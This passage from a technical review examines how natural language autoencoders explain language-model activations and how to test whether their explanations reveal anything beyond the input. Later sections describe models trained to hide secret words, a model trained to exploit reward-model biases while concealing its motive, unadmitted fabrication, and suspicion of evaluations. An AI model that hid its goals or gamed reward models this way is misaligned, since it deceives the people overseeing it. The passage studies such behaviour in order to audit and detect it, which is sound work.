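Suppose the shift is large, with ‖d‖² equal to 10 per cent of the total variance, and the property occurs in one activation out of 100. An explainer that never mentions the property lowers FVE by 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.10, or about 0.001. If the same shift occurred in half of all activations, leaving it out would lower FVE by 0.025. Auditors are often looking for rare properties, and FVE barely changes when the explainer omits them.

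Training does somewhat better than this average suggests, because GRPO compares explanations of one activation at a time. When an activation has the property, mentioning it removes an error of nearly a tenth of the total variance, which is a substantial reward. But the explainer gets few such cases to learn from.

Common content has much more influence. *some observations about nla explanations*, a forum post about the NLAs for open models, tested this by deleting paragraphs from explanations. Removing the first two, which describe the text in general, did little harm to the reconstruction, while removing the last, which describes the final token, did much more. Another post, *nla thought anchors*, found that the first sentence mattered most in explanations of activations taken as a model approached its answer to a question, so the weighting probably depends on the text and the position.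 That post also found that sentences important for producing the answer tended to be associated with lower reconstruction error, which means the objective sometimes rewards what an auditor wants.

Šekrst and Geld point out that FVE compares vectors, not claims, and that a single false claim barely changes the vector. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the reconstructor's output was about 22 degrees from the true activation. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" in one explanation made one of its nine claims false. Edits like this increased the angle by only 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

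For vectors of length 1, increasing the angle between them from 22 to 22.06 degrees raises the squared error by about half a per cent. Ordinary variation in wording can therefore affect the reward much more than whether any one claim is true.

FVE is also a poor guide when comparing NLAs for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5 throughout training, but it did best on four of the Anthropic team's five tests. The team warns that differences between the target models make the comparison hard to interpret.

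### Which abilities keep improving

Bazzani and Mossing tracked several abilities through 500 iterations of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, averaging the results over 12 runs, three for each of four NLA designs. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, the explanations kept getting better at revealing secret words and naming concepts the researchers had added to the activations, but got worse at naming a plausible technique for a mathematics problem and at indicating when a piece of prose was written. The reconstruction reward was still rising during this decline.

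Two other scores stayed roughly flat after iteration 100, and changing the NLA's design did not affect either one. One measured how well the explanations indicated a blog author's age, and the other measured whether they showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these scores may be flat because the activations don't contain the necessary information. The hint test depends on what the model would have answered without the hint, and earlier research found that NLAs and several related tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. The activations may also contain little information about the author's age, since even Claude Opus 4.8 was much worse at inferring age from text than at inferring the period or the writer's native language.

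They explain the declining scores the same way they explained the mathematics problems, saying that the activation holds the information but the information contributes too little to reconstruction. Their explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so a phrase that helps reconstruction a little more can displace one that an auditor would find more useful. Early in training, the explainer is still learning to report anything accurately, and almost every ability benefits. Later, different kinds of content compete for the limited tokens.

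Where scores kept rising, training may reward the information but the explainer may not yet have learned to report all of it. If so, longer training or better optimisation should help.

These accounts are plausible, but Bazzani and Mossing didn't test them directly. Training a probe on the same activations could help test the first. If the probe could identify an author's age much more accurately than the explanations do, missing information wouldn't be the reason for the flat score. If the second is right, a larger token limit should slow the decline, because new content would displace less of the old.

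Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw irregular progress, which suggests that a builder who keeps only the last checkpoint could miss the best one. They fine-tuned explainers from four points in training to answer questions about activations. The version from straight after the warm start sometimes did better than versions trained further with reinforcement learning. In the model with an implanted hidden motive, mentions of the motive generally increased over training but spiked around the halfway point, and the team doesn't understand why.

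### More information and more confabulation

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Gert Lek, Zixuan Xia and colleagues tracked the quality of the explanations themselves. They used Anthropic's recipe to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged the explanations in three roles. In the first, it saw only the explanation and answered questions about the text and the target model's behaviour. In the second, it checked each claim against the text. In the third, it looked for writing defects such as contradictions, unfinished sentences and repetition.

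One text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation called him Kristopher Ellis and then Tracy Ellzell. Both names count as false claims, and the contradiction between them counts as a writing defect.

To follow these problems over training, Lek and colleagues combined them into an index:

I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

R is the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and t = 0 is the end of the warm start, so the index starts at 1. Its correlation with FVE over training was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

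These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. FVE rises during training, and anything else that rises over the same period will correlate with it, whatever the cause. The index also combines two quantities that changed by different amounts. Late in training, explanations had on average about 1.4 to 1.6 writing defects each, which was 0.71 to 1.00 more than at the start, so the number had roughly doubled or more. The share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points and ended near 80 per cent, so it grew by about a sixth at most. Most of the rise in the index must therefore come from worse writing.

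Meanwhile, the explanations became more specific to their own activations. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that gave different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. They took the probability that the judge gave to a text's correct answer when it read that text's own explanation, and divided it by the probability when it read the other text's explanation. The natural logarithm of this ratio rose from about 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred updates. A value of 0.69 means that the correct answer was twice as probable with the text's own explanation as with the other.

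This score can rise because right explanations become more helpful or because wrong ones become more misleading. Without any explanation, the judge was at chance. The right explanation raised the judge's typical probability for the correct answer to 0.60–0.67 after the warm start and to 0.68–0.82 later. But most of the increase in the score came from wrong explanations becoming more misleading, as we would expect if explanations made more definite claims. Both effects leveled off after about 200 of the 1,600 updates, so the rest of the training added little information of this kind.

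Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. They took this as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage false claims directly. The results for small open models make that harder to accept as a general rule. In the separate experiment with warm-start summaries for Qwen2.5-7B, claims also became less truthful during training.

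Model size may explain some of the difference. When training rewards specific details, a small explainer that can't read them accurately has to guess, while a larger one may get enough of them right to keep its error rate steady. The studies also used different judges, and different models wrote their warm-start summaries. The studies' definitions may matter too, because Lek and colleagues count a detail as unsupported even if nothing in the text contradicts it. Nobody appears to have used the same judges to track small and large NLAs through training, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

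Higher FVE doesn't have to make the writing worse, because writing quality depends on the form of the reward as well as on how far training raises it. Removing the logarithm from the reward improved the writing at the same FVE, though it also slightly lowered scores on some tests.

### Why squared error rewards only the average

Lek and colleagues trace one weakness to the loss itself. For an activation h and a reconstruction u, both of length 1,

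‖h − u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² − 2h·u = 2 − 2h·u

If μ(z) is the average of the activations that explanation z could describe, the expected error is 2 − 2μ(z)·u. The best u points in the same direction as μ(z), which gives the minimum stated earlier, 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖.

This minimum depends only on the average, and this would still be true if the reconstruction weren't restricted to length 1. The best guess would then be μ(z) itself, with an error of 1 − ‖μ(z)‖².

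In the earlier example of four equally likely directions (right, left, up and down), the explanation "horizontal" conveys one bit but earns no reward.

### Flow-NLA

Flow-NLA keeps the explainer but gives the reconstructor a different task. The reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation,

x = a h + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise. It has to estimate the noise, which amounts to estimating the original activation.

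Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), b/a is 0.6, and the noisy copy happens to be a × (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to "up" as to "right". Without an explanation, the probabilities are 0.51 for right, 0.44 for up and 0.05 for the other two together. The best guess is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down and raises the probability of right to about 0.95. The best guess becomes (0.91, 0), and the squared error falls to 0.01.

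The explanation earns credit only for what the noise leaves open. If there is almost no noise, the copy reveals the activation and the explanation hardly matters. If there is nothing but noise, the task is ordinary reconstruction again. The reward therefore covers a range of noise levels:

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8 (almost all noise) to 8 (almost no noise). In the four-direction example, "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about log 2, the one bit it conveys. In practice, about 96 per cent of the variation used to rank competing explanations came from the middle half of λ's range.

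This reward is statistically justified because it is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor assigns to the activation. The constant is the same for every explanation of a given activation, so GRPO cancels it. The ordinary reward also corresponds to a log-probability, but for a reconstructor that can represent only one preferred direction with some scatter around it.

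Lek and colleagues first tried other rewards. One used a single random noise level each time, which often gave almost no signal. The right and wrong explanations differed in error by 0.003 at a nearly clean level, compared with 0.625 at a very noisy one. Another reward compared the true activation with 16 samples that the reconstructor generated from the explanation. FVE rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but the samples became too similar to one another. Outside the 64 main directions of variation, their variance fell from 96 to 78 per cent of the correct amount, a problem that FVE alone would not have revealed.

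The final version also scores explanations with a slowly updated average of the reconstructor's weights, so that rewards don't jump whenever the reconstructor changes. The table compares this version with ordinary training. All figures are percentages except writing defects, which are counts per explanation. The behaviour score combines accuracy on answers, refusals and requests for clarification.

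| Target model | Training | Questions about the text | Target's behaviour | Unsupported claims | Writing defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
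| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as informative and had considerably fewer defects, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Compared with the warm start, Flow-NLA mainly kept the share of unsupported claims from growing, and writing defects still increased by 0.23 to 0.32 per explanation.

The noisy task may not explain all of the improvement. The averaged reconstructor weights are another difference from ordinary training, and Lek and colleagues mention differences in how they ran the models. They also chose each checkpoint in the table by its usefulness between updates 1,300 and 1,600, long after the measure of specific information had leveled off, so the table doesn't show whether ordinary training would have done as well if stopped near update 200.

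Flow-NLA doesn't remove the reward for repeating the input either. With ideal reconstructors and a wide enough range of noise, the average improvement from having an explanation approaches the mutual information between explanation and activation. A quotation from the input increases this mutual information, just as a description does. The builder could give the reconstructor the input as well as the noisy activation, so that quotations add nothing new. Nobody appears to have tried this combination.

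Still, explanations improved with Flow-NLA's reconstructor, which can represent many possible activations where the ordinary one represents a single guess. This suggests that a more expressive reconstructor doesn't always make explanations worse. Besides making the reconstructor smaller, a builder can therefore change what it has to do.

### When to stop

Before training, the builder should choose a few tests that match the intended use, including some whose answers the input doesn't show. The builder should save checkpoints often early on, perhaps every 25 iterations up to 200 and every 50 after that. Iteration numbers from published runs are only a rough guide, because batch sizes and learning rates differ.

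At each checkpoint, the builder should measure FVE and the gain over the input on the same held-out activations. Scoring the explanations with a copy of the reconstructor frozen after the warm start also helps. If the pair's own FVE rises but the frozen copy's doesn't, the two models may be adapting to each other without the explanations becoming more informative to an outside reader. In Flow-NLA, the score from a frozen reconstructor rose from 0.332 at the start to 0.466 at update 200, so at least some of the progress carried over to the frozen copy. A frozen copy can also miss real progress, because it never learns to use new kinds of description.

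A language model can judge how many claims an explanation makes, how vague they are, and what share of them are supported. It can also count writing defects. The average length of quoted passages gives an early warning of copying.

The following figures are invented, and we assume that percentages vary by about 3 points between training runs.

| Iteration | FVE | Secret word named | Maths technique named | Claims supported | Writing defects |
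|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 9% | 12% | 38% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 30% | 33% | 36% | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.61 | 37% | 32% | 35% | 1.0 |
| 350 | 0.66 | 41% | 27% | 33% | 1.3 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 42% | 22% | 32% | 1.5 |

Iteration 200 is the best single choice for general auditing. Iteration 500 has the highest FVE, but between iterations 200 and 500, explanations name the secret word only slightly more often and the mathematical technique much less often, and the writing gets worse. Someone interested only in hidden knowledge might prefer iteration 350, and an auditor who can run two explainers could keep both.

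The builder can stop training once several checkpoints have passed without any of the chosen tests improving by more than the variation between runs. If an important score falls by more than that variation, it makes sense to go back to an earlier checkpoint, even if FVE is still rising. If there is a short final phase that rewards supported claims, the builder should run it after choosing a checkpoint and then repeat all the tests.

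Choosing the best of many checkpoints makes its scores look slightly better than they are, because some of them will be high by luck. The final results should therefore come from examples that played no part in the choice. Beside FVE, a builder should report the following:

- the target model and layer, and whether activations were rescaled to length 1;
- the lengths of the contexts and explanations;
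- the input-only baseline and the gain over it;
- the score with an independent reconstructor;
- the results for claims, writing and quotation;
- every test score at both the chosen checkpoint and the last one, with the number of training runs and the rule for choosing between checkpoints.

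## Testing whether a trained explainer reports something new

An explainer can score well on reconstruction, accuracy and writing without giving a reader any information beyond what the input shows. A builder should start with the tests that take the least effort, because any of them may reveal that a good score has a simpler cause.

### What the input leaves open

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* defines which claims a monitor can settle. Let π be one run of the target model, including its weights, the input and the whole computation. Let X(π) be whatever the monitor reads, such as the transcript or an activation. The monitor can settle the claims that are true of every run in which it would have read the same thing:

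A_X(x) = ⋂ { A(π′) : X(π′) = x }

Here A(π′) is the set of claims that are true of run π′. A monitor that reads only "4 * 7 =" can tell that the text contains a multiplication, but not that the model has computed 28 by layer 24, because another model could read the same text without computing 28 by that layer.

A monitor with both the transcript and an activation can therefore outperform a transcript reader only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. This is consistent with the earlier proof that an explanation adds zero bits, because that proof assumed a reader who knows the target model's weights. Here the weights may vary, so an explanation can give even a reader with unlimited computing power information about the model.

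It also follows that questions answered by the text can't show an advantage, even for a perfect explainer. But the definition doesn't account for the reader's ability. A weak reader may miss something the text settles, so the choice of reader affects most of the results that follow.

### An input-only reader

The builder gives a language model only the input and asks it the questions that the explanations are supposed to answer. If this model does as well as a reader of the explanations, the questions can't show that the explainer reports anything new.

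*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to two older methods for turning activations into text. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a prompt for an unmodified model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a model to answer questions about the activations at every position of a text. Each question concerned a fact about something in the input, such as the currency of the United States. The table gives the average share of correct answers across six kinds of fact.

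| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

In each column, the input-only reader was the same model as the target and had the same factual knowledge. Access to the activations gave no overall advantage. With Llama, LIT did significantly better on two kinds of fact, an athlete's sport and position, but its extra training in answering questions might explain that.

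Li and colleagues also trained a model on 8.8 million passages to recover the input from the activations, then gave the recovered text to an unmodified Llama. Llama's answers were again about 64 per cent correct on average. An explainer could therefore match LIT by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, and LIT's score on these questions can't show whether it worked this way.

A weaker reader can make explanations look more useful than they are. When Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about the writers of blog posts, essays and old prose, it did better from explanations than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, which shows that the text contained evidence Qwen3-8B had failed to use or report. That evidence was indirect, because Bazzani and Mossing had removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

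The comparison also helped Qwen3-8B by giving it up to 9,600 tokens of commentary on each blog post. This came from 64 explanations of up to 150 tokens each, eight at each of eight positions. Qwen3-8B's advantage may have come from the interpreting the explainer had already done, whether or not that work required the activations.

A builder should use at least two readers, a copy of the target model and the strongest model available. Each should answer questions from the text alone, from the explanations alone and from both together. Comparing the answers from the text alone with the answers from both shows what the explanations add. This is similar to the gain over the input, but it uses question answering instead of reconstruction.

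### An explanation written without the activation

To separate the effect of the activation from the effect of extra commentary, a second model can write explanations from the text alone, in the same format and with the same length limit as the explainer. In the blog test, Qwen3-8B could write 64 descriptions of each post from its text and then judge the author's age from those. If it did as well as with the explainer's explanations, the activations would not be responsible for the improvement.

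The reconstructor has adapted to the explainer's writing, so it will work less well on the control's texts. To make the comparison fair, the builder can train a fresh reconstructor on equal numbers of texts from each model, or compare the texts only through questions. The control model should also be at least as capable as the explainer, because any explainer would look good against a weak control.

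Researchers ran something close to this control on the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the target models about 900 fairly easy math competition problems and asked for answers with no written working. The NLAs then explained the activation at the last position before each answer.

Some explanations appeared to show intermediate steps. For a problem asking for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the explanation of Gemma's activation included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer, 2. But across the problems, the real explanations didn't lead to better reconstruction than explanations that a model could reasonably make up from the problem and the answer. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that the explainer had guessed the problem and the answer and invented the steps between them.

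Reconstruction on these problems was poor. Qwen2.5-7B solved 39 of the 123 easiest problems, and the NLA's reconstruction was closer to the activation than a single fixed vector was on only 10 of those 39. After the researchers corrected one bias that the reconstructions shared, more than three quarters were closer than the fixed vector. A builder who tests on a narrow set of inputs should compute the baseline on that set, because a good FVE on general text may not hold there.

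A control that matches the explainer doesn't prove that the explainer invented anything. If the control is a copy of the target model, it computes the same activation while reading the input and may be able to report some of what it computed. An unrelated model is a useful second control. When the target is a model fine-tuned to hold a secret, the control should use a version without that fine-tuning.

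### A mismatched explanation from a similar input

Next, the builder gives the reconstructor, or a reader, the explanation of a different activation. If the results hardly change, the explanations are too generic to contain much information about a particular activation.

The test's difficulty depends on the replacement explanation. One from an unrelated text is easy to reject, and both Chalnev's system and the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B passed that test almost perfectly. One from a similar text is harder to reject, as with the "Alice lent Bob a book" pairs that Lek and colleagues used. In the mathematics experiment, the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B distinguished different problems, but its reconstructions hardly responded when only the key number in a problem changed.

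The single-claim edits in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* are even harder to tell from the original explanation, which beat them only 60.2 per cent of the time. A good matching score doesn't help detect false claims, because they barely change it. When the reconstructor had to pick the right activation from 40, it succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time with the original explanations and 94.9 per cent with explanations containing a false claim. In the first comparison, one-word swaps that didn't necessarily make a claim false scored between 48 and 51 per cent, so the 60.2 per cent may reflect a weak sensitivity to truth.

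The comparison assumes that the NLA's original claim was true. In other tests of 7-billion-parameter NLAs, most claims had no support in the text, so some of these comparisons may have been between two false claims. That would push the result towards 50 per cent even if the reconstructor could distinguish true claims from false ones.

Passing a mismatch test doesn't rule out copying, because a quotation from the input also fits that input's activation better than another input's. The builder can make the test more informative by choosing what the two inputs share. For the activation at "4 * 7 =", an explanation of "2 * 14 =" has the right product but the wrong operands, while an explanation of "4 + 7 =" has the right operands but the wrong result. If the explanations mostly convey operands, substituting the first should worsen the reconstruction more than substituting the second.

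### A question the input doesn't answer

It is better to ask a question whose answer the tester knows but the text doesn't contain. For example, the tester can ask for the secret word that a model was trained to keep, because that word is in the model's weights.

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to hint at a word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then applied the original model's released NLA to the copies without further training. All three copies received the same four prompts, none of which contained any of the words.

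Three copies of a model each had a different secret word. In the prompt and the formatting tokens around it, where the text was identical for all three, explanations named the copy's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. An explainer that only repeated the text would have given the same answers for all three copies, so Torrielli and colleagues conclude that repeating the input can't explain the result.

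The explainer's own knowledge can't account for it either, because the explainer was never trained on the secrets. This is the cleanest evidence that an NLA can report something absent from the input, but the case is a favourable one because fine-tuning taught each model to keep returning to one word. A conclusion that a model reaches only once may be much harder to recover.

The same study shows why the questions themselves need testing. In attempts to make a model reveal an access code, a judge decided that 68 to 86 per cent of explanations were about the threat. But a model that was only obeying its instruction to protect the code could also produce explanations that met the judge's criterion. A builder should run the judge on harmless transcripts and subtract the percentage it flags there.

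Some facts that seem hidden are also visible to an attentive reader. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks with missing information that made them impossible to complete, and kept the cases where it made up the missing value without admitting it. Explanations of these cases included phrases such as "mock license records", while only about 1 per cent of explanations of honest transcripts suggested fabrication. But a person reading the transcript could also notice that no tool had returned the value. They couldn't see whether the model represented the value as invented, and the test doesn't show whether the explanations reflect such a representation or the explainer's own inference.

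### Predicting what the model will do

Explanations should also help someone predict the target model's behaviour. One predictor reads only the transcript, and another also reads the explanations. Both estimate whether a certain change to the prompt would alter the model's answer, and the tester then makes the change and runs the model. This test needs no label for the model's internal state, because the tester can check the estimates against the model's behaviour.

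Bazzani and Mossing report that Karvonen and colleagues ran such a test, called CHIVE, in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). The earlier finding that NLAs and several related tools did no better than the transcript alone comes from this test.

Bazzani and Mossing built a related test from multiple-choice questions. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it chose the wrong option, they asked it the question again without the mark. The mark had caused the error if Qwen3-8B now answered correctly, but not if it repeated the wrong answer. They collected 438 cases of each kind, with questions of similar difficulty, and tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could tell the two kinds apart using explanations taken at the final mark.

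This tests for a fact about the model, whereas the Anthropic team's earlier version tested only whether the marks were on correct answers, which is a fact about the text. But Opus 4.8 didn't see the questions, so the design still needs a comparison with a transcript reader.

Finding no improvement doesn't show that explanations contain nothing new. An activation at one position may hold little about how the model would respond to a different prompt, and an explanation can be right about an intermediate result that is irrelevant to the proposed change. Testing changes for which the explanation and the transcript lead to different predictions is more informative. A reader of the transcript might have thought the word "vodka" caused the unexpected Russian answer, but the explanations mentioned Russian before that word appeared. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne",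 the model still answered in Russian. One example is weak evidence, but a builder could collect many like it.

### When the explainer works out the answer itself

An explainer might pass several of these tests by recovering the problem from the activation and solving it itself. For "4 * 7 =", it could read the two operands and multiply them, and its explanation would contain "28" whether or not the target model had already computed it. The explainer has every layer of the target model and runs again for each token it writes, so it can do far more computation than the target model had done when it produced the activation.

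Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer could in principle draw inferences beyond what the activation encodes and describe something that isn't there. Li and colleagues found this problem in older methods, using a task in which the explainer and the target model knew different things. When the explainer knew a fact that the target model didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge. Those explainers were responding to questions, which invite plausible guesses. The Anthropic team argues that an NLA has no such cue because nobody asks it anything. The absence of a question makes guessing less likely for a topic like Russian, but a recovered arithmetic problem is itself a cue to guess an answer.

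Weakening the reconstructor can make the problem worse. If the reconstructor can't multiply, it has to rely on the explanation for the product, so training rewards the explainer for writing "28" regardless of how the explainer obtained it.

Suppose the target model's internal answer is correct on 95 per cent of training problems. An explainer that solves every problem correctly will name the model's answer 95 per cent of the time, while one that tries to read the answer from the activation succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Reconstruction favours the first explainer. But on the 5 per cent of problems that the model gets wrong, which are the cases an auditor most needs to understand, the first explainer never names the model's answer, while the second still does so 80 per cent of the time.

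The model's mistakes are therefore a useful test. In the mathematics experiment, explanations gave a reasonably clear account of the error for only two of 763 wrong answers. The better of the two explanations concerned the smallest *n* for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The explanation described a search for the smallest Carmichael number (a composite number that resembles a prime in certain tests), which is 561.

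Even this could be a guess based on the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 easily identified the mistake without the explanation. When the researchers gave Gemma itself the problem and the answer and asked it to make up an explanation, it mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts.

Šekrst and Geld compare reconstruction scores with the success of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse failed whenever the person asking didn't know the answer, which showed that it was responding to the questioner's posture. The equivalent test for an explainer uses facts it doesn't know and answers it wouldn't reach itself.

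### Changing the activation and keeping the text

A tester can directly separate reading from reasoning by changing what the activation holds without changing the text. Torrielli and colleagues did this by changing the target model's weights. Bazzani and Mossing achieved a similar effect by adding a vector for a randomly chosen concept. The explainer can't infer the chosen concept from the input or general knowledge, so if it names the concept, it must have read it from the activation. But an added concept may be easier to read than one that arises naturally.

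A more exact version would replace only a conclusion. Take the activation *h* for "4 * 7 =" and suppose the tester has found vectors v₂₈ and v₂₇ for the two products, for example from average activations on many multiplications. The edited activation is

h′ = h − v₂₈ + v₂₇

The operands still multiply to 28, but the stored product is now 27. An explainer that reads the product should report 27, and one that multiplies the operands should report 28. The tester should also put *h*′ back into the target model. If the model then answers 27, the edit changed a value that the model was using. As a control, a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activation at all. Nobody appears to have published this test for an NLA.

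This test follows a standard that Šekrst and Geld take from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas before it answered Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the answer became Sacramento. This experiment could have shown that the proposed account was wrong, which a reconstruction score can't do.

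Šekrst and Geld distinguish the part of an explanation that picks out a state from the part that describes what the state does. Suppose an explanation contains words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation. The claim about softening then improves the score only if its wording brings the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not the claim is true. The Anthropic team deleted claims to see which ones mattered, but Šekrst and Geld point out that all of those claims were about the input.

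A tester can also edit the explanation, reconstruct a state from each version, and steer the target model with the difference between the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanations and added the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector. They took this as evidence that the explanations captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but think it could equally represent the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of output.

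A random vector may also be too easy a comparison. In the mathematics experiment, correcting the explanation's mistake about Carmichael numbers and steering with the difference led Gemma to the right answer. But across 65 problems that seemed likely to respond to steering, a problem's own edit corrected the answer 11 times, and an edit from a random other problem did so 10 times. Steering in almost any plausible direction seems to have worked about as well as using the problem's own edit.

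Tests of whether a model suspects an evaluation need the same care. Anthropic reports that explanations showed such suspicion on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The measure rose and fell as expected when the team steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. But the model wrote new responses under steering, so the text changed along with the activations. Some of the explanations counted as showing suspicion only mentioned the format of a well-known benchmark, which a language model could identify from the text. Comparing the results with those of an explainer given only the text would show how much of the 26 per cent depends on the activations.

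### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

The best practical evidence that NLAs reveal something beyond the input comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden aim was to do whatever it believed a reward model, the system that grades answers during training, would score highly. Haiku had learned from synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

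The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about this experiment. To succeed, it had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the explanations across the response. Some of them described the habit as a known bias of reward models, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

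Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Agents had won this game before, but only with access to the training data. The NLA was trained only on general text that didn't include the synthetic documents.

The prompts don't mention the Oxford study, so the explainer couldn't have produced the finding by quoting them. It is less clear that the explainer read the finding from the activations. The team started the NLA from a copy of the misaligned model, so the explainer's weights already held knowledge of the study, and it might have recognised a chocolate recipe and recalled the study from there.

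Explanations from NLAs for a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models, and earlier research hadn't found that concept at those layers either. This counts against pure recall, because the layer should matter less if the explainer were only repeating what its weights contained. As a direct control, the team could give the same explainer activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 on the same prompts. They could also use an NLA trained on the ordinary model, as Torrielli and colleagues did with their secret words.

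Knowledge recalled from the misaligned model's weights would still be a discovery for an auditor who lacked it, but it wouldn't show that the model was using that knowledge when it wrote the recipe. The success rate is also low, and NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. An NLA did raise the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, but it didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining documents, where search alone worked well.

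### What each result allows a builder to conclude

| Test | Results so far | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Input-only reader | It matched or beat LIT and Patchscopes on average for Li and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 did well from text where Qwen3-8B did better from explanations. | If the reader ties, the questions can't show new information. If it loses, the explanations help a reader of that ability. |
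| Explanation written without the activation | On mathematics, real explanations reconstructed no better than plausible inventions. | If the real explanation wins, the activation contributed something. A tie leaves invention possible. |
| Mismatched explanation from a similar input | The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B told problems apart but hardly responded to a changed number. | A pass shows that explanations are specific, not that they are true or new. |
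| Question the input doesn't answer | For Torrielli and colleagues, explanations named a model's own secret word at 12–25% of positions and another model's at 2.8% or fewer. | Explanations can contain information that is absent from the text. This doesn't show how often they do. |
| Prediction of behaviour | In CHIVE, NLAs gave no improvement over the transcript. | A gain would show practical value beyond the transcript. No gain applies only to the behaviour and edits tested. |
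| Changed activation, same text | Explanations can name added concepts. Nobody appears to have tested a swapped intermediate result. | If the explanation follows the change, the explainer read it. If it follows the text, the explainer inferred it. |
| Audit of a hidden objective | Agents found the cause in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% without, with no training data. | NLAs can help auditors find what the prompts don't reveal. The source may be the activation or the explainer's own weights. |
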